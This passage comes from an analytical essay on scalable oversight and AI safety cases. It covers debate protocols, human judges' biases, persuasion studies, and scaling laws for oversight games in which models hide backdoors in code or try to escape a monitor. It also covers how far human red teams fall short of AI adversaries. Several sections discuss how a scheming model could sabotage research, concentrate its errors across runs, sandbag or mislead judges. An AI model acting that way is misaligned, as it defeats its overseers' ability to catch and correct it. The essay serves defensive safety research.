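2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice disputes one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
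4. That subclaim becomes the next question, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Take an obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and suppose that exactly one is false. Bob can give each step a probability of 99.9%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so if she disputes a step, it will turn out to be true about 999 times in 1,000, just as Bob estimated. She can't show that he was wrong, and his estimates don't support her conclusion. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be

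$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Bob can also do the same to an honest argument with this structure. If all 1,000 steps are true and he gives each one a 99.9% probability, Alice will find it very hard to show that he should have said 100%.

The protocol therefore needs the stability assumption that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. An argument with 10 steps would pass in this example, since $0.999^{10}$ is about 0.99. A long argument can also pass if it has more support than it needs. If 700 of 1,000 independent observations favour a conclusion that needs only a majority, slightly wrong estimates won't overturn it. After their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar view of which arguments a judge can trust.

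If the assumption fails, the protocol becomes less useful but not unsafe, because it gives no answer when an argument is unstable. A developer could still end up with a system that gives no answer to most of the questions it was built for.

### The debate safety case

A theorem about debate doesn't show that a particular AI system is safe to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what else a developer would have to show. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, on a question that would take people one or two weeks. This second copy sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The main danger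 they consider is that the system will sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the system.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

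Each claim depends on further premises, and human red-teaming is relevant to only some of them.

| Premise | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues want | What human red-teaming can add |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached near-best play | Proofs, diminishing returns from training, and assurance that the model isn't holding back | Almost nothing |
| Debate gives the same answers as an exhaustive examination | A proof | A counterexample, if an assumption is wrong |
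| People judge the final questions without much systematic error | Trial debates and comparisons with known answers | Direct evidence |
| The model that imitates the judges does so accurately | Tests showing that it isn't capable of scheming | Some evidence, if people attack the imitation too |
| The list of possible problems is complete | Enough red-teaming | Problems within human reach |
| The error rate stays low in use | Checks that continued training works as designed | Almost nothing |
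| The remaining errors are tolerable | Threat modelling with experts | Ideas for how sabotage might work |

Human debaters can't help support the claim about training, because their skill has no bearing on what the model has learned. Buhl and colleagues need a proof that good debaters exist within realistic computing limits, and then evidence that training has found them. So far they have only weak evidence, from a simpler kind of game, that training can find such debaters in a realistic time. They also need to rule out sandbagging during training. One early idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. They call the lack of reliable guarantees here a major gap.

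The claim about wrong answers is difficult because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide every branch. With ten replies at each of twelve stages, M would need $10^{12}$ verdicts, while a debate follows a single branch and needs one. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then argue that M's answers are true. The second step depends on the human judges, since M simulates their verdicts on every branch.

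### Keeping the system honest in use

A model that was honest in training might change its behaviour afterwards, so Buhl and colleagues propose that the company keep training the model while using it. The company would use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and would regularly retrain the model on the results. This works only if a few bad decisions can't do much harm before the next round of retraining.

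Suppose $\rho$ is the most harm that one decision can do, $k$ is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. If the initial training leaves an error rate of $\varepsilon'$, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most on the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per decision:

$$\frac{\rho k}{\sqrt{T}} + \rho\varepsilon'.$$

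As the company keeps using and retraining the system, the first term shrinks but the second stays the same, because retraining can't remove an error that the judge rewards.

To show that the remaining errors are tolerable, the developer would estimate how many bad actions effective sabotage requires. Suppose it takes 30, and each run in the datacentre has 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1%. A run would contain 10 bad actions on average. If errors occurred independently, the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in a million.

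However, a scheming model could choose when to make its errors. It could behave perfectly in two runs and take 30 bad actions in the third while keeping its average error rate at 1%. Buhl and colleagues recognise the danger of coordination between runs, and reset the datacentre partly to prevent it. They also assume that each error is as harmful as it could be. But their calculation requires a limit on errors within a single run, and an average over many runs doesn't provide one unless something stops the model from concentrating its errors in one run.

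The company would also debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If a bad paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. But if the paper exploits a belief that all the judges share, it could pass all five as easily as one.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The same distinction matters in training. Suppose one judge picks the wrong side at random in 30% of debates, whatever the topic, while another is right on 95% of topics but always wrong on the other 5%. The first judge makes six times as many mistakes, but the honest debater still wins 70% of the time on every topic, so a model trained on enough of these verdicts would learn to be honest. A model trained with the second judge would learn to lie on the topics that judge gets wrong.

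More data helps with random errors. In 100 debates before the first judge, honesty's measured win rate would typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points, and in 10,000 debates by less than half a point. More debates before the second judge would only give the model more chances to learn when lying wins.

This is why Buhl and colleagues need good human input, meaning that human judges favour correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They leave out questions that involve value judgements because moral and emotional biases are probably less common in technical research, but reasoning mistakes would remain.

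### A study of confirmation bias

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who know a model's conclusion can still judge its answers well. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who believes a model is usually right may therefore look for reasons to agree with it.

In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct, and the researchers chose the questions so that it was right on exactly three of the four. Each person made an initial guess, questioned the model freely and then gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half of the participants read arguments that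 a model had written for both answers.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

| Experiment | Help available | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
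|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 55% | 75% |
| First | Conversation with the model | 69% | 75% |
| First | Conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% | 75% |
| Second | Model's answer and online research | 74% | 75% |
| Second | The same, with the list of points to investigate | 73% | 75% |

In every condition, people could have done at least as well by accepting the model's answer without checking it. In the first experiment, the conversation moved people towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. For someone who started undecided, the average shift would raise their confidence in a wrong answer to about 69%, compared with 82% for a right one. In the second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research, even when those answers were wrong.

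Reading both sides helped a little. It made people less inclined to follow the model, and they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

The researchers also looked at 72 conversations in which someone gave the right answer even though the model was wrong at first. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several responses, or did both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that catching contradictions would work against a model that is good at deceiving people.

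They also reanalysed the experiment in which Bowman and colleagues had found that people with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right if their conversation with the assistant went beyond one exchange. They may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy becomes less useful as models learn more, because people will know better than the model on fewer questions.

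This is good evidence that people can make errors in a consistent direction, even when nobody has trained the model to exploit those errors. It is weaker evidence about debate, because neither experiment used a full debate and the participants knew which answer the model preferred. Designers could hide that preference, although Recchia and colleagues think judges may often guess it. Debate also doesn't correct every bias, since judges may favour the more familiar of two answers whichever side defends it.

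### What human testers can establish about judges

Human red teams could contribute a lot to the premise about judges. They can test judges on questions with known answers, using arguments that might play on a bias, and measure how often the judges go wrong. If they find a type of claim that regularly misleads people, the designers can change the rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to make systematic errors. They also want more research into how well people judge questions with checkable answers, which errors are common and how many judges to use.

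Blocking would work only if the honest debater recognises the trap and can reach the same conclusion in another way. The dishonest debater could also block questions that would expose the lie, so the designers would have to limit how many each side can block. An experiment with human debaters could test such a rule long before a powerful model exists.

But showing that people answer 98% of test questions correctly isn't enough. A trained debater would try to steer each debate towards the other 2%, so the questions that reach the judge in training won't be a random sample of the test questions. Buhl and colleagues account for this in their premise about people, which requires good verdicts on the questions people will actually have to judge. But the testers don't know which questions those are, because they depend partly on how the AI debates. The testers may also miss unknown biases, and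 success on mathematics problems may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers.

### Where the proofs may not apply

The theorems describe idealised games, and Buhl and colleagues don't claim to have closed the gap between those games and real training. It remains unclear whether ordinary training could find suitable debaters at a realistic cost. Experts may also know things from long experience that nobody can turn into a chain of arguments, in which case the system won't be able to defend some true answers.

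A more serious worry is that people could find an argument for a false answer convincing even after hearing every possible objection. Prover-estimator debate was designed to prevent obfuscated arguments, but it lacks cross-examination, so Alice could shift the meaning of a word between subclaims, as dishonest debaters did in the earlier physics debates. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination. Human red-teaming can evidently reveal a missing assumption even when the case for safety rests mainly on a proof.

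Nobody yet knows how often the stability assumption holds for real research questions. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence blank in their safety case and list stability among the things that experiments should examine. Most earlier debate experiments used short stories and went through few levels of argument, so they provide little evidence about this. Researchers could start now by slightly varying the probability of each step in arguments that experts actually use and seeing how often the conclusion changes.

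The safety case also applies only where no small set of mistakes can be catastrophic. For more dangerous uses, the claims that the model stays honest and that its errors are tolerable both fail, because a single bad action might cause a catastrophe and retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to extend the argument, such as debating many candidate actions before the system takes one. They say the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques, which seems right.

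### A safety case can omit a hazard

Even a valid argument can overlook something. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines an argument that Google DeepMind published about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind claimed that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic understanding of its own situation, and tests suggested that it lacked at least one of these.

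Six reviewers, who had limited contact with DeepMind, spent about a day a week for three months on its safety case. They found that DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, and that "internal deployment" could mean a small research group or a company of about 185,000 people. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They also couldn't tell whether it was meant to cover ordinary mistakes, or people misusing a model that was also scheming.

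The reviewers then looked for severe harm that occurred without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated \$2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than \$460 million. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily someone could cause such damage on purpose without being caught. Knight's loss was also below the reviewers' own \$1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case supports their main point that someone with privileged access may need only one bad change to get through.

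They judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They also objected that the tests couldn't rule out sandbagging. Not all of these criticisms apply to the debate safety case, because it is about what training encourages a model to do, whereas DeepMind's argument was about what a model can't do. But the debate case also relies on experts to list the ways things could go wrong, and a proof about debate won't identify any danger the experts miss.

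Researchers in system safety have begun to question how AI developers build safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) propose rethinking the foundations of frontier AI safety cases. Their definition ties a safety case to a given context. This matters a great deal for debate, because an argument about a model in an isolated datacentre wouldn't justify giving the same model internet access, even if every theorem in the argument were correct.

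### Current practice at OpenAI

OpenAI published its first guidelines for training safety cases on 28 September 2026. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour. The company was still working on a framework to turn its practices into rules.

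The measures that The Indian Express lists are mostly practical. Developers should clean their training data, penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, and set limits on how often a model recognises that it is in a test. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what models do and use live monitoring that can stop a training run automatically. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

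By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Later that month, OpenAI proposed that all developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This monitoring might catch a model that breaks into a server, but it wouldn't necessarily help a judge recognise a wrong answer that neither the judge nor the monitor can check.

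## How far human adversaries fall short of AI ones

When a human red team fails to break an oversight protocol, how strongly that suggests the protocol is safe depends partly on how much more capable the AI is than the team. Researchers used to argue about this gap mostly by analogy to chess programs and broken ciphers. Since 2025, several groups have measured it by giving people and AI systems the same task. The ideal comparison would set skilled people and a trained AI against the same oversight protocol. None of these groups did that, so each result covers only part of the question.

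### Expert persuaders against AI

The most thorough of these comparisons is about persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which people or AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 text conversations. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. Each effect in the table is the rise in agreement compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

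| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice, 8 of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

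The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, earned £30 an hour for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions the researchers had given it. They could also see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. The coaching raised their effect by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points comes from the coaching experiment alone. Calculated in the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points rather than 4.6.

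A red team needs only one very good attacker, and a group average might miss that person. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates, which cover 275 people, was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Their method pulls each estimate towards the average of the person's group, which makes exceptional people look less exceptional. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

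In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes didn't last. At a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The fading is some reassurance about political persuasion but not much about oversight, because a judge gives the verdict straight after the debate.

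### What a limit on length and pace removes

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the coaching experiment, the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' average reply length and speed in some conversations. In those conversations, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

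The researchers think the AI normally wins by giving more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it could write freely and about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so persuasive AI isn't always dishonest. But a judge like these participants would reward a model for making more claims, whether or not they were true.

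The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. They still tied with the limited AI, which made 12 claims and had longer conversations (6.4 turns against 4.7). So each of the debaters' claims was, if anything, more effective.

Sceptics about human red teams can fairly say that even world-champion debaters, with coaching and good prizes, fall short of what ordinary commercial models can already do. The models were also only following instructions. Nobody had trained them on these participants' reactions, whereas training on a protocol would train a model on the judge's verdicts.

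Someone who trusts human red teams can reply that a protocol doesn't have to let the AI write 294 words at a time. Barnes and colleagues allowed 250 characters for a whole argument, or roughly 40 words, slightly less than the AI's limit in this experiment. Debate can still be useful under a tight limit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters had at most 100 words a turn, and the human judges still became more accurate. If the real protocol has a tight limit, human testers under the same limit are a much closer match for the AI.

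This is a good argument for limits, and probably the experiment's most practical lesson for protocol design. But limits don't fully close the gap, because the limited AI only tied with the coached debaters, the best-prepared group. Random workers had about half the coached debaters' effect, so a red team of ordinary recruits would probably still be well behind the limited AI. Training could also still find the most misleading 40 words, and a limit restricts the honest side too, whose arguments in the physics debates were already very long. The researchers limited length and pace together, so it's unclear which made the difference. Pace may matter less to a judge who reads a finished transcript.

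The experiment also differs considerably from an oversight protocol. It measured changes in attitude on policy questions, which often have no correct answer, and it had no opponent to challenge the AI's 37 claims. The persuaders and participants were strangers who could communicate only by typing. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and people couldn't start a reply while waiting for their partner. The researchers acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed people down more than real conditions would.

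### Lying about questions with known answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing deception. Participants took a ten-question quiz, including trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as they answered. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

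| Persuader | Followed when arguing for the right answer | Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 points |

Claude was more persuasive than humans both when honest and when lying, but its advantage was about three times as large when it was lying. The difference in the last column matters most for training. Honesty worked better than lying for both humans and Claude, but Claude's margin was about seven points smaller. Testing this simple protocol with humans would therefore have overstated its safety for a model that is now old and fairly weak. Many of the quiz takers presumably knew some answers already, which helps honest persuaders, so honesty's margin could be much smaller on questions they knew nothing about.

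As in the persuasion experiments, nobody argued back. Claude's influence also faded over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Judges who see many outputs from one model might become similarly wary of it, although a model in training would be changing its approach at the same time.

It isn't clear why the AI persuades better than people do. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in the conversations from their own study and found that the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so conviction can't explain their result. A developer who wants human testers to reproduce the AI's advantage needs to know what causes it, and the cause may differ between models.

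### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Comparisons with present models don't show what happens when the gap gets larger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between AI systems. One side, which they call the Houdini, tries to get around oversight. The other, the Guard, tries to stop it. They played up to 14 models against each other in four games and gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as chess federations do for players. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

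$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

At equal ratings, each side wins half the time, and a 400-point lead gives the stronger side ten-to-one odds of winning. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They hypothesized that skill at a game stays flat until a model is good enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more intelligence doesn't help. For the oversight games, they mostly needed the rising part.

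They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the untrusted model were 400 general points ahead of the first trusted overseer. These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model helps align a slightly stronger one, and the chain fails if any step fails.

| Game | Set-up | Who gained from more general skill | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
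|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer | Both, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge tries to pick the right side after three rounds | The judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a fault that the attacker hid in a program | The attacker, much more than the reviewer | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | The monitor, not the escaping AI | 9.4% |

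Debate's 51.7% success rate is by far the highest, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time, so it amounts to almost no oversight. A better sign is that stronger debaters didn't mislead the judge more often, probably because the honest side improves along with the dishonest one. This is some evidence that human testing transfers better for debate than for protocols with a single adviser. However, the debate results come from only 20 questions in each of four sets, and on one set stronger judges didn't do noticeably better either.

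In Backdoor Code, the stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better than weaker models at hiding working backdoors from the reviewer. Their advantage was in programming, and a human red team with good programmers could probably match the programming skill of these models.

The fitted lines don't support extrapolation to a much stronger AI. The models' general ratings run from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no pair of models was 400 points apart. A chain of smaller steps would still have to end outside that range. The estimates also assume that skill never levels off, although the researchers hypothesize that it eventually does. They acknowledge that they told models to deceive instead of training them to, and that Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability. All the Guards were AI systems, so the data don't show where a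 human judge or red team would fall on these lines.

The framework is still useful for showing what a developer would need to know. Suppose human testers fool a judge in a certain share of their attempts, and the AI is $\Delta$ points ahead of them in general skill. Let $m$ be the number of points that an attacker gains at this particular task for each point of general skill. The Elo formula then gives

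$$\text{AI's odds of success} = \text{testers' odds} \times 10^{m\Delta/400}.$$

If the testers succeed 5% of the time, their odds are 1 to 19. An AI with a 400-point general lead would succeed about 34% of the time if the slope $m$ is 1, about 14% if it is 0.5, and still 5% if it is 0. The same human result could therefore be alarming or reassuring depending on the slope, which nobody has measured for debates with human judges.

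Later work suggests that the general skill gap may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The three included the pair with the widest skill gap, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

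According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs where debate didn't help, the judges checked much less once a critic was present, and tended to summarise its objection instead. The researchers warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their critics were also free to say what they believed, so the experiment is better evidence about how useful debate is than about how well it resists a dishonest critic.

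### Attacks on model safeguards and on software

Late in 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that human red-teamers still beat automated methods at getting past AI models' safeguards. The red-teamers in its experiment competed for $20,000 in prizes.

That advantage may not last. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 combinations of an attacking model and a target, using tricks that people also use, such as role-playing. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. However, no people took part in the study, and the forecast represents a human attacker by a fixed score on a test of general knowledge.

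The forecast doesn't carry over directly to oversight protocols, because the target there is often a human judge, who doesn't improve with each new generation of models, while the attacker does. Worryingly, attackers' success in the study was more closely related to their knowledge of subjects like psychology and health than to their knowledge of science and engineering, and the first kind is presumably more useful against people.

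By 2026, the most striking comparisons between human and AI attackers came from computer security. Lin, Jones and colleagues tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, December 2025). The agents were better at searching systematically and attacking in parallel, and some versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical interfaces. Because people and AI had different strengths, a failed attack by one would have been incomplete evidence about whether the other could succeed.

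A few months later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes the company's claim that this flaw had escaped every human reviewer of the code and every fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000.

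Independent accounts confirm that the flaws were real. In El Observador's *Nadie las había visto*, Mauro Eldritch, a volunteer who helps maintain OpenBSD, said that nobody had seen these flaws before and that Anthropic had sent working fixes with them. In Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, the security researcher Niels Provos said he checked and found that he had written the faulty OpenBSD code himself as a doctoral student. He wondered when a person had last looked at it, and thought most hackers would have skipped it because they assumed others had already examined it thoroughly.

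The OpenBSD flaw is weaker evidence of superhuman skill than its age suggests, since people may have missed it because nobody was looking there. The same may be true of the strange strategy that beat the Go program. A human red team can also miss obvious attacks if everyone assumes that somebody else has already tried them.

Neglect is a less convincing explanation for the flaws missed in radare2, a program-analysis tool with more than a million lines of code. Its maintainer, pancake, writes in *Myths in R2Land* (2026) that he had spent years looking for flaws with fuzzers and other tools. Early in 2026 he also fixed everything that an OpenAI security system had found. That autumn he received 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner, each with a way to reproduce the problem, and he found no false alarms among them. He had missed hundreds of flaws despite years of searching with good tools.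 However, radare2 is a hobby project that depends mainly on one person, so the case doesn't show how a large team of experts would compare with AI.

An AI's advantage over human attackers may be smaller when the target is a human judge instead of software. When an attack crashes a program, the attacker knows immediately that it worked, and a model can try again for about $20, based on the cost of the OpenBSD search. Human verdicts are slow, expensive and inconsistent. But the advantage could return if the developer uses a model to imitate the judges during training, since an AI can query that model as cheaply as it can run a program.

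### Ways to strengthen a human red team

The simplest way to offset the gap is to give people more time, which imitates the AI's ability to produce a lot of material quickly. At the elite debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would take almost nine minutes. Organisers could let testers spend an hour on each reply and show the judge only the finished transcript. This would probably help more than extra preparation, since 16 hours of research and 7 of practice still left the debaters behind the AI. But extra time doesn't imitate training, in which a model can learn from an enormous number of attempts.

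Larger prizes make human adversaries more persistent and attract new ones, which imitates some of the breadth of an automated search. In July 2024 Google raised its rewards for reporting security flaws, by up to 200% for the most serious ones. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that more high-value reports came in afterwards, partly because experienced researchers shifted their attention and partly because new top researchers joined. Barnes at first offered her dishonest debaters no pay, so prizes might have helped her a lot. But prizes can't draw out a skill that nobody has. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a new persuader from any of their groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. On that estimate, a thousand new recruits would include at most about one person who could beat it.

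Testers can also have full knowledge of the protocol, including its exact rules, the judges' instructions and a large set of past verdicts. This stands in for what a model would learn about the judge during training. It seems essential, because otherwise testers may fail only because they lack information the AI would have. But testers who know the rules may still not know how to exploit them. The coached debaters barely improved despite detailed feedback on their earlier conversations. Full knowledge also doesn't reproduce how training reinforces tricks that nobody has recognised.

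Choosing judges who know less than the testers recreates the AI's advantage in knowledge without requiring smarter testers, as when a physicist argues before a layperson. Some evidence suggests that the choice of judge matters. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points with those who knew more. But a less informed judge doesn't make the testers more inventive, and experts may have weaknesses that laypeople don't share.

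Weakening the judge can also change which protocol looks best. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest AI judge did 6.3% better with the collaborative protocol, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A developer who tested only very weak judges might therefore reject debate even for stronger judges who could have used it well. It would be safer to test judges at several levels of knowledge and see whether the advantage of arguing honestly shrinks as the gap between debater and judge grows.

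Giving human testers an AI assistant reproduces more of an AI adversary's advantages than any other adjustment in their favor, because it gives them speed, broad knowledge and the ability to produce many attacks for comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately prevented such help by disabling copying and pasting, so their results don't show how well people and AI would do together. The assistant would also have to be willing to deceive. Panfilov and colleagues had to remove the safety training from their attacking models because models with it often refuse to take part.

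The AI assisting the red team is still weaker than the model the developer plans to train, and nobody has trained it against this particular judge. The maintainer of radare2 fixed everything that one advanced AI found, but another company's model found hundreds more flaws later the same year. A developer could also let the assistant practise automatically against a model of the judge and keep whatever attacks work. Most of the attacking skill would then come from the AI, and people would mainly choose targets and check the results, much as in the tests that Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed.

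## What a run of failed attacks proves

When a red team finds nothing, however well equipped it is, the developer is left with a count, such as 300 attempts and no successes. The standard calculation of what this result proves assumes that the attempts are independent and that future attacks will be like past ones. An oversight test satisfies neither assumption very well.

### The zero-failure bound

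Suppose each attempt to break a protocol succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in the others. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 failed attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 1%. A red team would need about three million failed attacks to lower that limit to one in a million.

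Over a million training episodes (an invented figure), a 1% success rate would mean the protocol rewards a bad result 10,000 times. How much this matters depends on how those successes are spread across strategies. If every dishonest strategy wins only 1% of the time, training will discourage dishonesty. If one strategy in a hundred wins every time, training is likely to settle on that one. A red team that picks strategies at random has the same 5% chance of a clean run in both cases, so its result can't distinguish them.

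Red-team attempts usually aren't independent either. Suppose ten people make 30 attempts each, and each person keeps returning to one favourite idea. The evidence may then be worth closer to ten attempts than 300, and the limit from ten is 26%. The judge can also make attempts dependent, for instance if catching one liar makes the judge more suspicious in later attempts.

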